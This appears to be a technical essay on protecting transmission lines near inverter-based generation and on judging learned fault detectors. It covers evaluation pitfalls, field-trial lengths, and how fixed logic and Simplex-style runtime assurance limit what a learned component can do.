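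Inverters can cause a distance element to mistake a real fault for a blown fuse in its voltage circuit, because the check for a blown fuse relies on a surge in current that inverters may not supply during a fault. In May 2024, a fault involving all three conductors lowered the voltage at a solar plant's line from 102 to 79 percent of nominal, but the current rose only from 2.5 to 7 percent of nominal. The relay therefore treated the drop as a lost voltage signal and kept its voltage-dependent elements blocked for 500 ms after the fault had cleared. The fault was on another line, but the relay could have missed one on its own line during that time.

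### Four responses

Engineers can change the inverter, the relay's settings or the principle on which the relay works.

| Response | Relay logic and settings | What protection newly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the inverter's fault current | Fixed | Inverter software that meets the specification |
| Compare currents at both ends of the line | Fixed | A communication channel |
| Switch settings groups | Settings change in service | Correct information about which sources are connected |
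| Use travelling waves or state estimation | Fixed | Fast measurements, or an accurate model of the line |

### Requiring usable fault current

IEEE 2800-2022, a standard for inverter plants on the transmission grid, requires inverters to supply extra reactive current when the voltage falls. In one common design, each 1 percent drop in voltage adds 2 percent of rated current. During an unbalanced fault, most inverters must also supply negative-sequence current that leads the negative-sequence voltage by 90 to 100 degrees, much as a synchronous generator does. *Impact of Inverter Based Resources on Impedance Based Protection Functions* (2020) tested how a similar requirement in Germany's grid code affected a commercial relay.

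The inverter's current limit complicates this requirement. Suppose a short circuit between two conductors changes the positive-sequence and negative-sequence voltages by 40 percent each. The common design would supply 80 percent of rated current in each component, and the faulted conductors would carry √3 × 80, or 139 percent. An inverter limited to 120 percent has to supply less, about 69 percent in each component if it cuts them equally. The standard prefers equal cuts but doesn't require them. Patel and colleagues found that supplying 70 percent in one component and 35 percent in the other raised the voltage on the healthy conductor by about 10 percent. They recommend requiring nearly the same ratio of voltage change to current change in both components.

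Timing is a bigger problem for fast relays. According to Kasztenny and colleagues, the standard allows 2.5 cycles for the response and 4 cycles for it to settle (42 and 67 ms at 60 Hz). High-voltage relays traditionally act on about one cycle of data, and the fastest relays and breakers can clear a fault in 25 ms. An inverter can therefore comply with the standard and still supply the right current too late.

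The standard also allows an angle of up to 150 degrees for doubly fed wind turbines, which connect to the grid partly through an inverter and partly directly. In the events that Nagpal and colleagues describe, directional elements worked correctly at 130 degrees but failed at 155. A turbine at the permitted limit could therefore cause them to fail, and *Eliminating the Need for a Less Strict Requirement* notes that the standard acknowledges possible harm to relays.

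In 2026, compliance was still incomplete. The manufacturer's model of the inverter in the Florida study did not meet the negative-sequence requirement, and many older plants were built before any such standard existed. Even when an inverter complies, a firmware update can change its fault current and force engineers to redo the protection study. In February 2026, FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* approved rules that require planners to specify the short-circuit data they need and to compare their grid models with recorded behaviour at least every 24 months. Better models help engineers choose settings, but they don't make the inverter's current easier for a relay to use.

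Kasztenny and colleagues propose a simpler rule for the inverter, which would keep relay logic simple by making the inverter's fault current more predictable. At the start of a fault, the inverter's ordinary controls would freeze for at least two cycles, and its software would add the current that a fixed reactor would draw at the measured voltage. If the reactor's impedance were five times the rated voltage divided by the rated current, losing all the voltage would add 20 percent of rated current. This is small, but it would appear almost immediately and at a predictable angle. The proposal would suit relay manufacturers, and two of its three authors work for one, so the claim that it adds no cost needs confirmation from inverter manufacturers.

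### Comparing the two ends of the line

Line differential protection is much less sensitive to the inverter's behaviour. Suppose a relay pair trips when the currents entering the two ends of a line add up to more than 1,200 A. If the grid feeds 5,000 A into a fault from one end, the relays trip whether the inverter supplies 300 A or nothing from the other end. In the Florida tests, the differential elements operated within two cycles even when the inverters were the only source at their end.

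The protection might not work when inverters are the only source. If the breaker at the grid end were open and the inverter supplied 300 A, the total current would be well below the setting. The engineer needs either a lower setting or another element, such as one that trips after a delay when the voltage is low.

The main new dependence that differential protection adds is on the communication channel. If the channel fails, the usual backup is a distance element, which may fail in the same conditions that led the utility to choose differential protection. If the channel is out for 0.1 percent of the year and a nearby line for five days, both are out at the same time for about seven minutes a year on average. This assumes the outages are independent, which is a poor assumption in a storm.

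An event in October 2018 shows the risk of depending on a signal from the other end of the line. A tree caused a fault on a short line from a 102 MW wind plant. The relay at the grid end tripped correctly, but someone had miswired its trip signal to the wind plant. The plant's current had dropped almost to zero within two cycles, so its own distance element did not operate. The plant stayed connected to the isolated line for about 10 seconds, then tried to restart just as the utility's automatic controls were about to reclose the breaker. The plant and the grid were not synchronised, so reclosing could have damaged the equipment. Low-voltage backup protection eventually disconnected the plant.

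Utilities already use differential protection near inverters, including on the line in the Florida study. Nagpal and colleagues conclude in their 2025 review that differential and zero-sequence elements remain reliable but that utilities do not use them everywhere. Their list of events contains one exception, from August 2019, when harmonics from a 163 MW wind plant caused a negative-sequence differential element to misoperate without a fault.

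### Switching settings in a microgrid

Suppose a microgrid has a maximum load of 200 A, and its inverters can supply 240 A into a fault. While the microgrid is connected to the main grid, the grid supplies another 3,000 A, so a relay on one of the microgrid's circuits may measure 3,240 A. When the microgrid runs as an island, the same fault draws only 240 A.

Mukherjee and colleagues give typical pickups of 150 to 200 percent of maximum load for utility relays and about 110 percent for microgrid sources. The engineer might therefore choose 400 A for connected operation and 220 A for the island. A relay left at 400 A after separation misses the 240 A fault, while a harmless surge of 350 A can trip one left at 220 A after reconnection.

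The island's 220 A setting is also very close to the 240 A fault current. With the same inverse-time curve, the relay would take about 8 seconds to trip, so the engineer would need a fixed delay of perhaps 0.3 seconds instead. Many inverters briefly stop supplying current at low voltage, and during that time even the lower setting would not detect the fault.

The position of the breaker that connects the microgrid to the main grid can select the settings group. Mukherjee and colleagues also suggest that the inverters could signal the relay, since they typically detect separation, or that the relay could detect separation itself from low negative-sequence current during a fault. The last method needs no communication channel but delays the choice until the fault has started. A fault that causes the separation may also continue while the relay is disabled during the group change, unless the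 engineer has programmed both pickups into one group.

A fixed alternative keeps an overcurrent element and a low-voltage element active all the time. The overcurrent element detects faults while the microgrid is connected to the grid, and the low-voltage element detects them while it is islanded. But a short circuit lowers the voltage throughout a small microgrid, so the low-voltage element cannot easily locate the circuit to disconnect. Mukherjee and colleagues report that small and medium microgrids already used separate settings groups for the two modes by 2022, but warn that even eight groups may be too few for larger microgrids with sources in several places.

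### Travelling waves and state estimation

A short circuit suddenly changes the voltage at one point, which sends waves along the line at nearly the speed of light. Relays at the two ends can compare when the first wave arrives. A wave takes about 0.38 ms to travel the length of the 113.6 km line in Namibia, so the arrival times differ by about 0.38 ms if the fault is beyond the line and by less if it is on the line.

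Traveling-wave relays detect the wave that the fault itself produces, before the inverter's controls have had much effect. They need very fast sampling and precise timing, and those that compare both ends of the line also need a communication channel. A fault that starts when the voltage is near zero produces only a weak wave, so engineers still need backup protection that works on another principle.

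Some fast relays use incremental quantities instead, which are the differences between the present voltages and currents and those a few cycles earlier. Kasztenny and colleagues say many modern relays already use them. Inverters cause problems for this method too, because their current limiting can distort the changes the relay measures. *Analysis and Enhancement of Incremental-Quantity-Based Distance Protection With Grid-Forming Inverters* (2026) examines this problem in simulations of inverters that set their own voltage and frequency.

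Fast relays are used outside the laboratory. NamPower has connected its fast relays to the breakers, and *Line protection considerations for systems with inverter-based resources* (Chowdhury, 2024) lists transient-based protection among the options for lines near inverters. These examples don't show how widely utilities use transient-based protection.

State-estimation protection checks whether measurements fit a model of a healthy line. If the line has an impedance of 10 ohms and carries 300 A, the voltage should fall by 3,000 V along it. A drop of 9,000 V doesn't fit, so the relay trips. If the model wrongly uses 12 ohms, it predicts 3,600 V, and the relay must tolerate a 600 V error even when the line is healthy. The method also needs synchronised measurements from both ends. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a proposed version for microgrids, but it is much less established than differential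 protection.

### How much adaptation inverters require

Inverters are still a minor cause of misoperations. Hasan and colleagues cite NERC data from 2025 that attribute 5 percent of misoperations to inverters, and explain that synchronous generators usually still supply enough fault current. Their own relays worked correctly with the whole grid in service and in ordinary cases with one piece of equipment out. Inverters' share of misoperations will probably grow as synchronous generators retire.

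Changing a setting would not have fixed the directional element in the Florida tests, because the angle moved by about 120 degrees within three cycles. Engineers have to disable such an element or replace it with one that doesn't depend on the inverter. For grid-forming inverters that do not comply with IEEE 2800, the NREL presentation *How Inverter-Based Resources (IBRs) Affect Protection Relay Elements* (2025) recommends disabling elements that depend on regulated negative-sequence current. An engineer can do this once, and the relay doesn't need to change its own settings.

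Nagpal and colleagues call for adaptive protection, along with more disclosure of how inverters work. Disclosure has to come first, because nobody can calculate a suitable setting for each state of an inverter without knowing what makes it change state. In January 2025, for example, one battery plant repeatedly switched between unbalanced current, balanced current and none during a single 1.1-second fault.

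Adaptation is easier to justify where the fault current changes for a reason that engineers can measure. In the microgrid example, opening or closing one breaker changes the fault current more than thirteenfold, and two settings groups cover both positions. On a transmission grid, synchronous generators may shut down every sunny afternoon and restart in the evening. The infeed that affects backup distance relays would change every day instead of only during occasional outages, so switching between pre-studied reaches would be more useful. Neither case requires a relay that calculates new settings or learns from data.

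## Judging a learned fault detector

A fixed threshold works badly where faults and ordinary load produce similar currents, as they can near inverters. A learned detector can combine many features of the waveform, so it may find a difference that no single threshold captures. Researchers have published many such detectors, often with nearly perfect results in simulation. Before letting one trip a breaker, an engineer needs to know how well it will perform on a real line.

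### From simulated faults to a trip score

Recordings of real faults on any one line are scarce, so the engineer usually starts with a computer model of the line and simulates short circuits, varying their location, type and resistance. The simulations should also include harmless events, such as energising a transformer, so that the detector can learn to ignore them. The engineer labels each case "fault" or "no fault".

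*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by a working group of the IEEE's relaying committee, describes one such data set for a 12.47 kV distribution line. The researchers combined 160 fault distances, 25 metres apart, with three fault types and seven fault resistances, for a total of 3,360 cases. One of the algorithms identified the fault type correctly every time. But every case was a fault, so the result doesn't measure false trips.

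The engineer next cuts a short window from each waveform, typically 1 to 100 ms long (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025, *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*). The engineer then calculates features from the window, such as the size of the current or the energy in its high frequencies. A deep neural network can instead learn features directly from the raw waveform.

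*A review of machine learning applications in power system protection* (Porawagamage, Dharmapala and colleagues, 2024) outlines the usual training procedure. An algorithm adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce its errors on a training set. The engineer compares versions on a separate validation set, then measures the chosen version's performance on a test set not used in training. When data are scarce, the engineer can divide the training data into, say, five parts and train five times, each time keeping a different part for validation.

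A test set can be too easy even when it is separate from the training set. If the engineer divides the 3,360 cases at random, a fault at 1,000 metres may go into the training set and an almost identical one at 1,025 metres into the test set. The detector can then pass the test by treating the second fault like the first. A harder test would exclude a whole range of distances or resistances from the training set.

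Finally, the engineer has to choose the score at which the relay trips. The detector typically gives each window a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, most trips may be unnecessary if faults are much rarer in service than in the training set. Suppose the training set contained equal numbers of faults and harmless disturbances, but in service there are 1,000 harmless disturbances for every fault. If the scores are accurate for the training set, a score of 0.9 means that the waveform is nine times as likely in a fault as in a harmless disturbance. In service, the odds that this waveform comes from a fault are then 9 to 1,000, or a probability of about 0.9 percent.

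The cost-threshold rule gives a better threshold. If a missed fault is 20 times as harmful as a false trip, the rule requires the odds of a fault to be at least 1 to 20 before tripping. The waveform must therefore be at least 50 times as likely during a fault as without one, which corresponds to a score of 50/51, or about 0.98. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if a missed fault were 1,000 times as harmful as a false trip.

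### One fault among 1,000 disturbances

Suppose the detector catches every fault and trips falsely on 0.1 percent of harmless disturbances. If the line has one fault and 1,000 harmless disturbances a year, the detector will trip about twice a year, once correctly and once falsely. The table compares this with a test set that contains as many faults as harmless disturbances.

| | Balanced test set | One year in service |
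|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1,000 | 1 |
| Harmless disturbances | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faults caught | 1,000 | 1 |
| False trips | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| Share of trips that are correct | 99.9% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a relay that never trips | 50% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In service, a relay that never trips is as accurate as the detector, because each makes one error in 1,001 decisions. For this reason, Oelhaf and colleagues warn that accuracy is misleading when one kind of case is much more common than the other.

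Many researchers therefore report the F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of trips that are correct. It equals 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of faults caught, FP the number of false trips and FN the number of missed faults. A relay that never trips scores zero. But the formula gives a missed fault and a false trip the same weight. Suppose there are ten faults. A detector that catches nine and never trips falsely scores 0.947, and one that catches all ten but trips falsely once scores 0.952. The scores are almost equal even if the first detector's missed fault does 20 times as much harm as the second's false trip.

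*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism of accuracy and F1. It instead evaluates detectors by their security, dependability and timing, and by how much these vary with operating conditions. This is a clear improvement because an engineer can compare the results with the requirements for an ordinary relay.

The calculation above counts each disturbance once, but a detector in service may examine a new window every millisecond, or about 31.5 billion windows a year. If one in a million caused a false alarm, there would be about 31,500 a year, although many would come in clusters because neighbouring windows overlap. Oelhaf and colleagues add that researchers often align their training windows with the start of the fault. This can't be done for a relay in service, because the start time isn't known in advance.

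### What the published studies tested

Oelhaf and colleagues searched two databases for studies published between 2020 and 2024, added some by hand and reviewed 119 in total. Many reported nearly perfect accuracy, mostly on simulated data without noise, missing measurements or communication delays. Only 19 studies (16.0 percent) used any real-world data, and two of the 119 released their code. In 23.5 percent of the studies, the researchers described performance only with general statements of accuracy.

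Other omissions make the results hard to check. More than half of the studies didn't give the sampling frequency, and about a third left out the voltage level. Without the sampling frequency, an engineer can't tell whether an existing relay could take the measurements the detector needs.

The review also covers several tasks. Some detectors decide whether there is a fault, while others assume there is one and identify its type or estimate its location. Of the 119 studies, 43 dealt with location, where an error usually sends a repair crew to the wrong place without disconnecting anyone. High accuracy at classifying or locating faults is useful, but it doesn't show that a detector can be trusted to trip.

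Three papers from 2026 address these weaknesses. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* attributes the difficulty of comparing studies to their different simulations, features and performance measures. *EvEMTBench* provides a shared set of waveforms and fixes the test conditions, so that only the detector varies. It tests detectors in conditions like those of their training, in deliberately different conditions, and on another grid, with and without further training there.

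*EvEMTBench* includes trivial and conventional methods in its comparison. A trivial method, such as one that always gives the same answer, shows how much of a score comes from the mix of cases. A conventional method shows whether machine learning was necessary. The benchmark uses simulated waveforms, so a detector that does well on it still needs to be tested on real faults.

The third paper, *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026), examines how a detector trained at one relay performs at another on the same network. Measurements differ between relays because they depend on each relay's position relative to the fault, the network's layout and the power flow. A distance element also needs new settings at each location, but an engineer can calculate them from the line's impedance. If a learned detector needs retraining at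 each location, every relay has its own decision rule, and each rule needs its own evidence that it works.

### How long a field trial would take

PSRC illustrates the scarcity of real faults with figures from the State Grid Corporation of China. The company's roughly 620,000 km of high-voltage lines have around 2,000 faults a year, or about one for every 310 km.

The table uses the formula for failure-free demands to show how long a trial would have to last to support each claim with 99 percent confidence, provided that the detector misses no faults.

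| Lines in the trial | Faults a year | Misses fewer than 1 in 100 | Misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line of 310 km | 1 | 459 years | 4,603 years | 46,050 years |
| 1 percent of the network | 20 | 23 years | 230 years | 2,303 years |
| The whole network | 2,000 | 12 weeks | 2.3 years | 23 years |

The last two rows assume that every relay runs the same detector. If each line has its own trained version, the first row applies to each version. Retraining also restarts the trial, and PSRC warns that a detector may need retraining whenever the network's layout or operating conditions change.

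Evidence about false trips accumulates much faster. To make only one false trip for every 20 correct ones, the detector in the earlier example would have to trip on no more than 0.005 percent of harmless disturbances. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 60,000 harmless disturbances without a false trip. Sixty lines with 1,000 harmless disturbances each per year could provide that many in one year, while the detector records its decisions without being connected to a breaker.

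Old recordings could shorten the trial for missed faults. If a detector caught all 10,000 faults in a utility's recordings, that would support a miss rate below about 1 in 2,200 with 99 percent confidence, provided the recordings were new to the detector and representative of future faults. Data scarcity is partly a problem of access. Oelhaf and colleagues found that 82.5 percent of studies gave other researchers no access to their data. They explain that confidentiality agreements and laws on critical infrastructure often prevent utilities from sharing recordings, and that many utilities don't archive them in a usable form.

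A utility may know little about the disturbances it has recorded. In one project that PSRC describes, researchers obtained 1,013 disturbance recordings, made between 2007 and 2010, from a utility in the southwestern United States. The utility's log identified only 84 of them, of which 58 were faults. The researchers used an algorithm to sort all the recordings into 19 groups of similar events, then used their knowledge of power systems to identify the unknown groups.

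The researchers still had too few examples for training, so they simulated 3,495 events, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on 81 of the identified recordings. PSRC reports that it recognised faults with complete success. This is encouraging evidence that training on simulated events can work for real faults. But even if the classifier recognised all 58 faults, that would only show with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below about 5 percent.

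### The relay engineers' objections

PSRC's working group points out that ordinary relays already classify patterns by comparing a feature, such as impedance, with a threshold based on physics and experience. The group therefore asks why a learned detector should do better if it uses the same features, and why anyone should expect more abstract features with no clear relation to the physics to work.

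A learned detector can sometimes distinguish faults from load by combining features. Two features may each overlap between faults and load when considered separately but differ when considered together, and an algorithm can find such a combination and fit a boundary to it. But it can't recover information that the features don't contain. If an inverter supplies the same current during a fault as it does to ordinary load, training can't enable the detector to distinguish the two from the current alone.

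The second question is harder because the answer depends on the data. PSRC describes three sources of training data. Recordings from the protected line are the most credible, but there are too few. Recordings from other lines add examples, but their patterns may not match the protected line's. Simulations can cover every combination of fault location and resistance, but real faults often look different from simulated ones. PSRC concludes that engineers must evaluate a detector on field data no matter how they trained it.

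PSRC recommends testing a learned fault detector on at least two critical scenarios with real data, a surprisingly low minimum, although it adds that complex applications may need many more. If a detector passed two randomly sampled tests, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails no more than 78 percent of the time. Choosing difficult scenarios may reveal a serious weakness sooner, but it doesn't establish a failure rate.

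PSRC also argues that even a 99.9 percent success rate would mean dozens of errors a day across a large grid. It doesn't show the calculation, and the result depends on what counts as a decision. If only faults count, a 0.1 percent failure rate would mean missing two of State Grid's 2,000 faults a year. Dozens of errors a day are plausible only if harmless disturbances count too. For example, 8,760 lines with 1,000 harmless disturbances each a year would require 24,000 decisions a day, and a 0.1 percent failure rate would cause 24 false trips a day.

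A learned detector with 99.9 percent accuracy could easily be much worse than the relays it is meant to replace. North American utilities and power plant owners reported 1,085 misoperations in 2024, about three a day, across all kinds of protection. If each of the continent's 30,014 transmission circuits also experienced 1,000 harmless disturbances a year, existing protection would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. The real number of disturbances is unknown.

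PSRC complains that many researchers propose to replace proven methods, even ones that fail only occasionally, without showing why the replacement should be better. They also tend to study one relay in isolation. A detector that trips 50 ms sooner than the old relay may look better in such a study but upset the coordination with neighbouring relays.

### What has reached the field

PSRC lists two applications already in use. One is a neural network in a commercial relay that helps decide when to reclose a breaker. When one conductor shorts to earth, some relays disconnect only that conductor and reconnect it after a pause, typically less than a second. During the pause, the two healthy conductors induce a voltage in the disconnected one, which can keep a small arc burning at the fault. If the breaker recloses while this secondary arc is burning, the fault returns and the relay has to trip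 again.

The arc distorts the voltage on the disconnected conductor, and the voltage becomes smoother once the arc goes out. Engineers had already written rules to detect this change from harmonics and the voltage angle. But arcs vary widely, so the manufacturer added a neural network as another criterion. PSRC's example network has nine neurons in three layers. The manufacturer trained it mostly on simulations, along with many recordings of real arcs from customers around the world. The relay weights each criterion and combines the results, which reduces the risk if the network makes an error.

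PSRC shows the network's output for three recordings. In one, the arc went out about 300 ms after the trip, and the network detected this quickly. In another, the arc kept burning throughout the pause, and the network correctly indicated this all along. In the third, the arc went out and then struck again. The network detected both changes, but its output was less steady afterwards. The recordings show how the function works, but three are far too few to estimate how often it fails.

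The consequences of an error are also limited. If the network wrongly indicates that the arc has gone out, the relay recloses onto a fault and trips again, as a relay with a fixed pause sometimes does. If the network wrongly indicates that the arc is still burning, the conductor stays disconnected longer than necessary. Neither error prevents the relay from clearing the original fault. When the network is right, it can shorten the pause, which in one case PSRC describes could have been 0.5 seconds instead of 1.2.

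The other application is a program that searches for good distance relay settings by simulating faults. A Colombian utility used it after a blackout in which a relay on a short 115 kV line failed to trip. The program's settings scored 50.2 percent on its own measure of performance, compared with 27.8 percent for conventional ones. The engineers examined these settings and found that the immediate zone could trip for some faults beyond the far end of the line. They accepted the settings but added a 100 ms delay to that zone.

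Neither application can open a breaker by itself. The neural network contributes to a decision about reclosing, and the Colombian program's settings took effect only after engineers reviewed them. In 2023, PSRC described practical deployment as "still at a very early stage", but it included only applications that its members knew about. Manufacturers and utilities may have gone further since then. The working group has approval to prepare an updated edition, according to PSRC's summary of the report in the trade magazine PAC World.

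### When the alternative is no detection

A learned detector is most justified for faults that existing relays can't detect. If a conductor breaks and falls on dry ground or ice, the current may be lower than ordinary load current, so an overcurrent relay won't trip. The current also varies with the surface and the arcing, so it is hard to describe with a simple physical model. This high-impedance fault rarely damages the utility's equipment, but it can start a wildfire or electrocute someone who touches the conductor.

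New York State Electric & Gas tried using a neural network to detect faults in Binghamton in 1991. The system sampled the current 80 times per cycle and processed about ten seconds of data at a time. The researchers trained it on more than 300 data sets, each a field recording or a combination of field recordings. They found that the network needed the current's rate of change as an input. In a test with a 13 kV conductor lying on ice, the network's output was much the same with and without the fault until they added this input, which made the difference obvious.

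PSRC considers the project a successful demonstration, and the team obtained two patents. However, PSRC's account doesn't give the rates of missed faults or false alarms, and neither can be determined from the 300 sets used for training. The project shows that a neural network can detect some high-impedance faults, but it doesn't establish that the network should be allowed to disconnect customers.

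A learned detector for high-impedance faults can be worth using even if it performs at a level that would be unacceptable elsewhere. Suppose a distribution network has 20 of these faults a year that its relays miss, along with 100,000 harmless disturbances. A detector that catches 60 percent of the faults and trips on 0.1 percent of the disturbances would catch 12 faults a year and cause 100 false trips. It would be worth using if a missed fault were more than about eight times as harmful as a false trip, as it could easily be when a conductor falls in a dry forest.

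Now suppose the 20 faults are ordinary short circuits, and the existing relays miss only 0.5 percent of them, or one every ten years. If the learned detector catches 60 percent of those misses, it will catch one extra fault about every 17 years and still cause 100 false trips a year. Using it would be justified only if a missed fault were at least about 1,700 times as harmful as a false trip. The detector is the same in both cases, so the difference in the result comes from the protection already in place.

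If engineers have no good physical model of a fault, they can't simulate it reliably, so they need real examples to train the detector as well as test it. Utilities can create some by dropping a live conductor onto different surfaces, but PSRC notes that such tests are expensive, can damage equipment and are becoming less common. Missed faults also leave few records. If nobody reports a fallen conductor, the utility may label the recording a harmless disturbance and later train the detector to ignore similar faults.

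## Limiting what a learned component can do

A learned detector that makes too many errors to control a breaker by itself may still be useful if fixed logic limits the harm from those errors. The engineer then needs less evidence about the detector, because the limits hold even when it is wrong. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers three ways to do this: switching to another component, supervising the learned one within safe limits, and redundancy.

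### Five degrees of authority

| What the learned component may do | Errors it can cause | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Advise an engineer | None directly | The engineer's own judgement |
| Propose settings | Missed faults and false trips | A check before anyone loads the settings |
| Delay or block a trip | Late trips and missed faults | A maximum delay |
| Cast one vote among several | Either, if other votes are also wrong | The number of votes required |
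| Trip or hold off alone | Missed faults and false trips | Backup protection, for missed faults only |

Restricting a learned component to giving advice limits its authority only while people still check that advice. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that drivers were supposed to monitor Tesla's Autopilot actively but did not always do so.

A program that proposes settings has less direct authority than one that votes, but a bad setting affects every disturbance until someone corrects it, while a bad vote affects only one. It helps if the proposal is in a form that people or simple software can check. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a neural network that steers an aircraft around another one by proposing 19 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, instead of moving the rudder or throttle.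 Other software can check the route before the autopilot follows it. The network succeeded in 98 percent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters, but its designers concluded that it needed a separate safety layer.

A detector can block trips in two ways, similar to the permissive and blocking schemes between relays. The relay can require a signal from the detector before it trips, but then it can't trip if the detector has crashed. Letting the relay trip unless the detector sends a blocking signal is better for dependability, because the relay can still trip after a crash.

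If a detector can block a trip only for a limited time, missing a fault delays the trip but doesn't prevent it. The Omburu–Khan line in Namibia has a critical clearing time of 240 ms. The relay at Omburu took 14 ms to trip. If its breaker had failed, backup logic would have waited 120 ms before tripping other breakers, which might have needed another 63 ms to open. The total is 197 ms, so a detector on this line could safely delay a trip by about 40 ms at most.

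One commercial relay uses a neural network's output as one of several inputs in deciding when to reclose. If tripping depends on a single detector, backup protection may clear a fault that the detector misses, but nothing prevents its false trips.

### Joining a detector to a relay

Suppose a group of lines has 100 faults and 100,000 harmless disturbances a year. A conventional relay misses 2 percent of the faults and trips on 0.01 percent of the harmless disturbances. A learned detector misses 10 percent and trips on 0.1 percent. Joining them with OR lets either one open the breaker, while AND requires both to agree.

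With OR logic, the chance of a missed fault is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent, and the chance of a false trip is 1 − (0.9999 × 0.999), or about 0.11 percent. With AND logic, the chance of a missed fault is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8 percent, and the chance of a false trip is 0.0001 × 0.001, or one in 10 million.

| Arrangement | Missed faults a year | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Relay alone | 2 | 10 |
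| Detector alone | 10 | 100 |
| Relay OR detector | 0.2 | 110 |
| Relay AND detector | 11.8 | 0.01 |
| Any two of two relays and the detector | 0.43 | 0.02 |

A component that can only add trips may reduce security, while one that can only block them may reduce dependability. Compared with the relay alone, OR prevents 1.8 missed faults a year but adds 100 false trips, so it is worthwhile if a missed fault is more than about 56 times as harmful as a false trip. AND prevents ten false trips but adds nearly ten missed faults, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fault is at most slightly more harmful than a false trip, which is unusual.

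All these figures, including the apparently best ones in the last row, assume that the devices err independently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant systems remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. If the detector misses the same faults as the relay, the OR scheme still misses two a year and adds 100 false trips. If the two relays in the last row miss the same faults, they outvote the detector and again miss two a year.

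If a learned detector and a relay are combined with OR logic, so that either can trip the breaker, the pair can't miss a fault that the relay alone would have detected. If they are combined with AND logic, so that both must agree, the pair can't trip when the relay alone would not have. These limits hold however badly the detector was trained, and even when it makes the same errors as the relay, though shared errors can remove the benefit of combining them.

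The engineer can also limit the false trips that OR adds. For example, a counter could disconnect the detectors on all lines after the first trip that no conventional relay confirms, and keep them disconnected until an engineer has reviewed that trip. This matters most when every line has the same detector.

### The Simplex architecture

OR and AND logic suits a component with a yes-or-no output. For one that controls something continuously, engineers can use the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A complicated controller runs most of the time, while a simple, verified monitor watches the system and, if necessary, hands control to a simple, verified controller. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complicated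 one.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one does the sorting. The result is always correct because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

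Engineers often can't check a control command this way because nobody knows the one correct command, but they can check whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command. If it could, the command is acceptable, even if it is poor. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is new and complex, and its secondary software is based on control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should fly only where the secondary software could keep it stable.

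Engineers have to verify that the complicated software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. The simple part only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that it doesn't have to do everything the complicated controller does.

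### One handover, step by step

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the architecture on a pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The complicated controller was a neural network with 769 parameters. The simple one multiplied the errors in two angles and two speeds by fixed numbers and added the results.

The monitor combines the same four measurements into an instability index. The researchers calculated beforehand that the simple controller can recover the pendulum whenever the index is below 1. A handover then goes as follows:

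1. The network balances the pendulum with a new motor command every 4 ms. Every 2 ms, the monitor checks the index and whether the network's latest command has arrived.
2. Someone pushes the pendulum, and the network's response makes it less stable.
3. The index reaches 1. The monitor disconnects the network and connects the simple controller.
4. The simple controller brings the pendulum back towards upright.
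5. The index falls below 0.1, and the monitor reconnects the network. The gap between 0.1 and 1 prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

In the recorded test, the pendulum recovered and the network resumed control. Across 10,000 samples, calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds. The network's commands took 0.29 to 3.98 ms to arrive, so the slowest met the 4 ms deadline by only about 0.02 ms. This narrow margin is a good reason for the monitor to check for late commands as well as instability.

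The researchers also simulated starting points along the edge of the recoverable region, with the pendulum's properties changed by 5 percent, and the simple controller didn't fail from any of them. They acknowledge that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee. The pendulum results show how a handover works, but one recorded push isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

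Aviation engineers call this kind of supervision runtime assurance. The standard ASTM F3269-17 describes how to use it to bound the behaviour of unmanned aircraft with complex functions. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applies it to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images, while monitors use satellite positioning, conventional image processing or inertial sensors to estimate how far the aircraft has deviated from the centreline. In one afternoon demonstration, the engineers deliberately used a network trained only on morning images, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

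NASA has flight-tested a similar separation. Ancel (2024) describes safety functions for unmanned aircraft that run independently of the unassured autopilot and can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through a pilot.

Some systems blend the two controllers instead of switching. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of such a system on a modified F-16. The computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft started its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. From this prediction, it calculates the smallest margin h to any limit. The backup's share of control is

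λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a number the engineers choose. When the margin is zero, the backup has full control. When βh is 1 its share is 37 percent, and when βh is 3 it is 5 percent.

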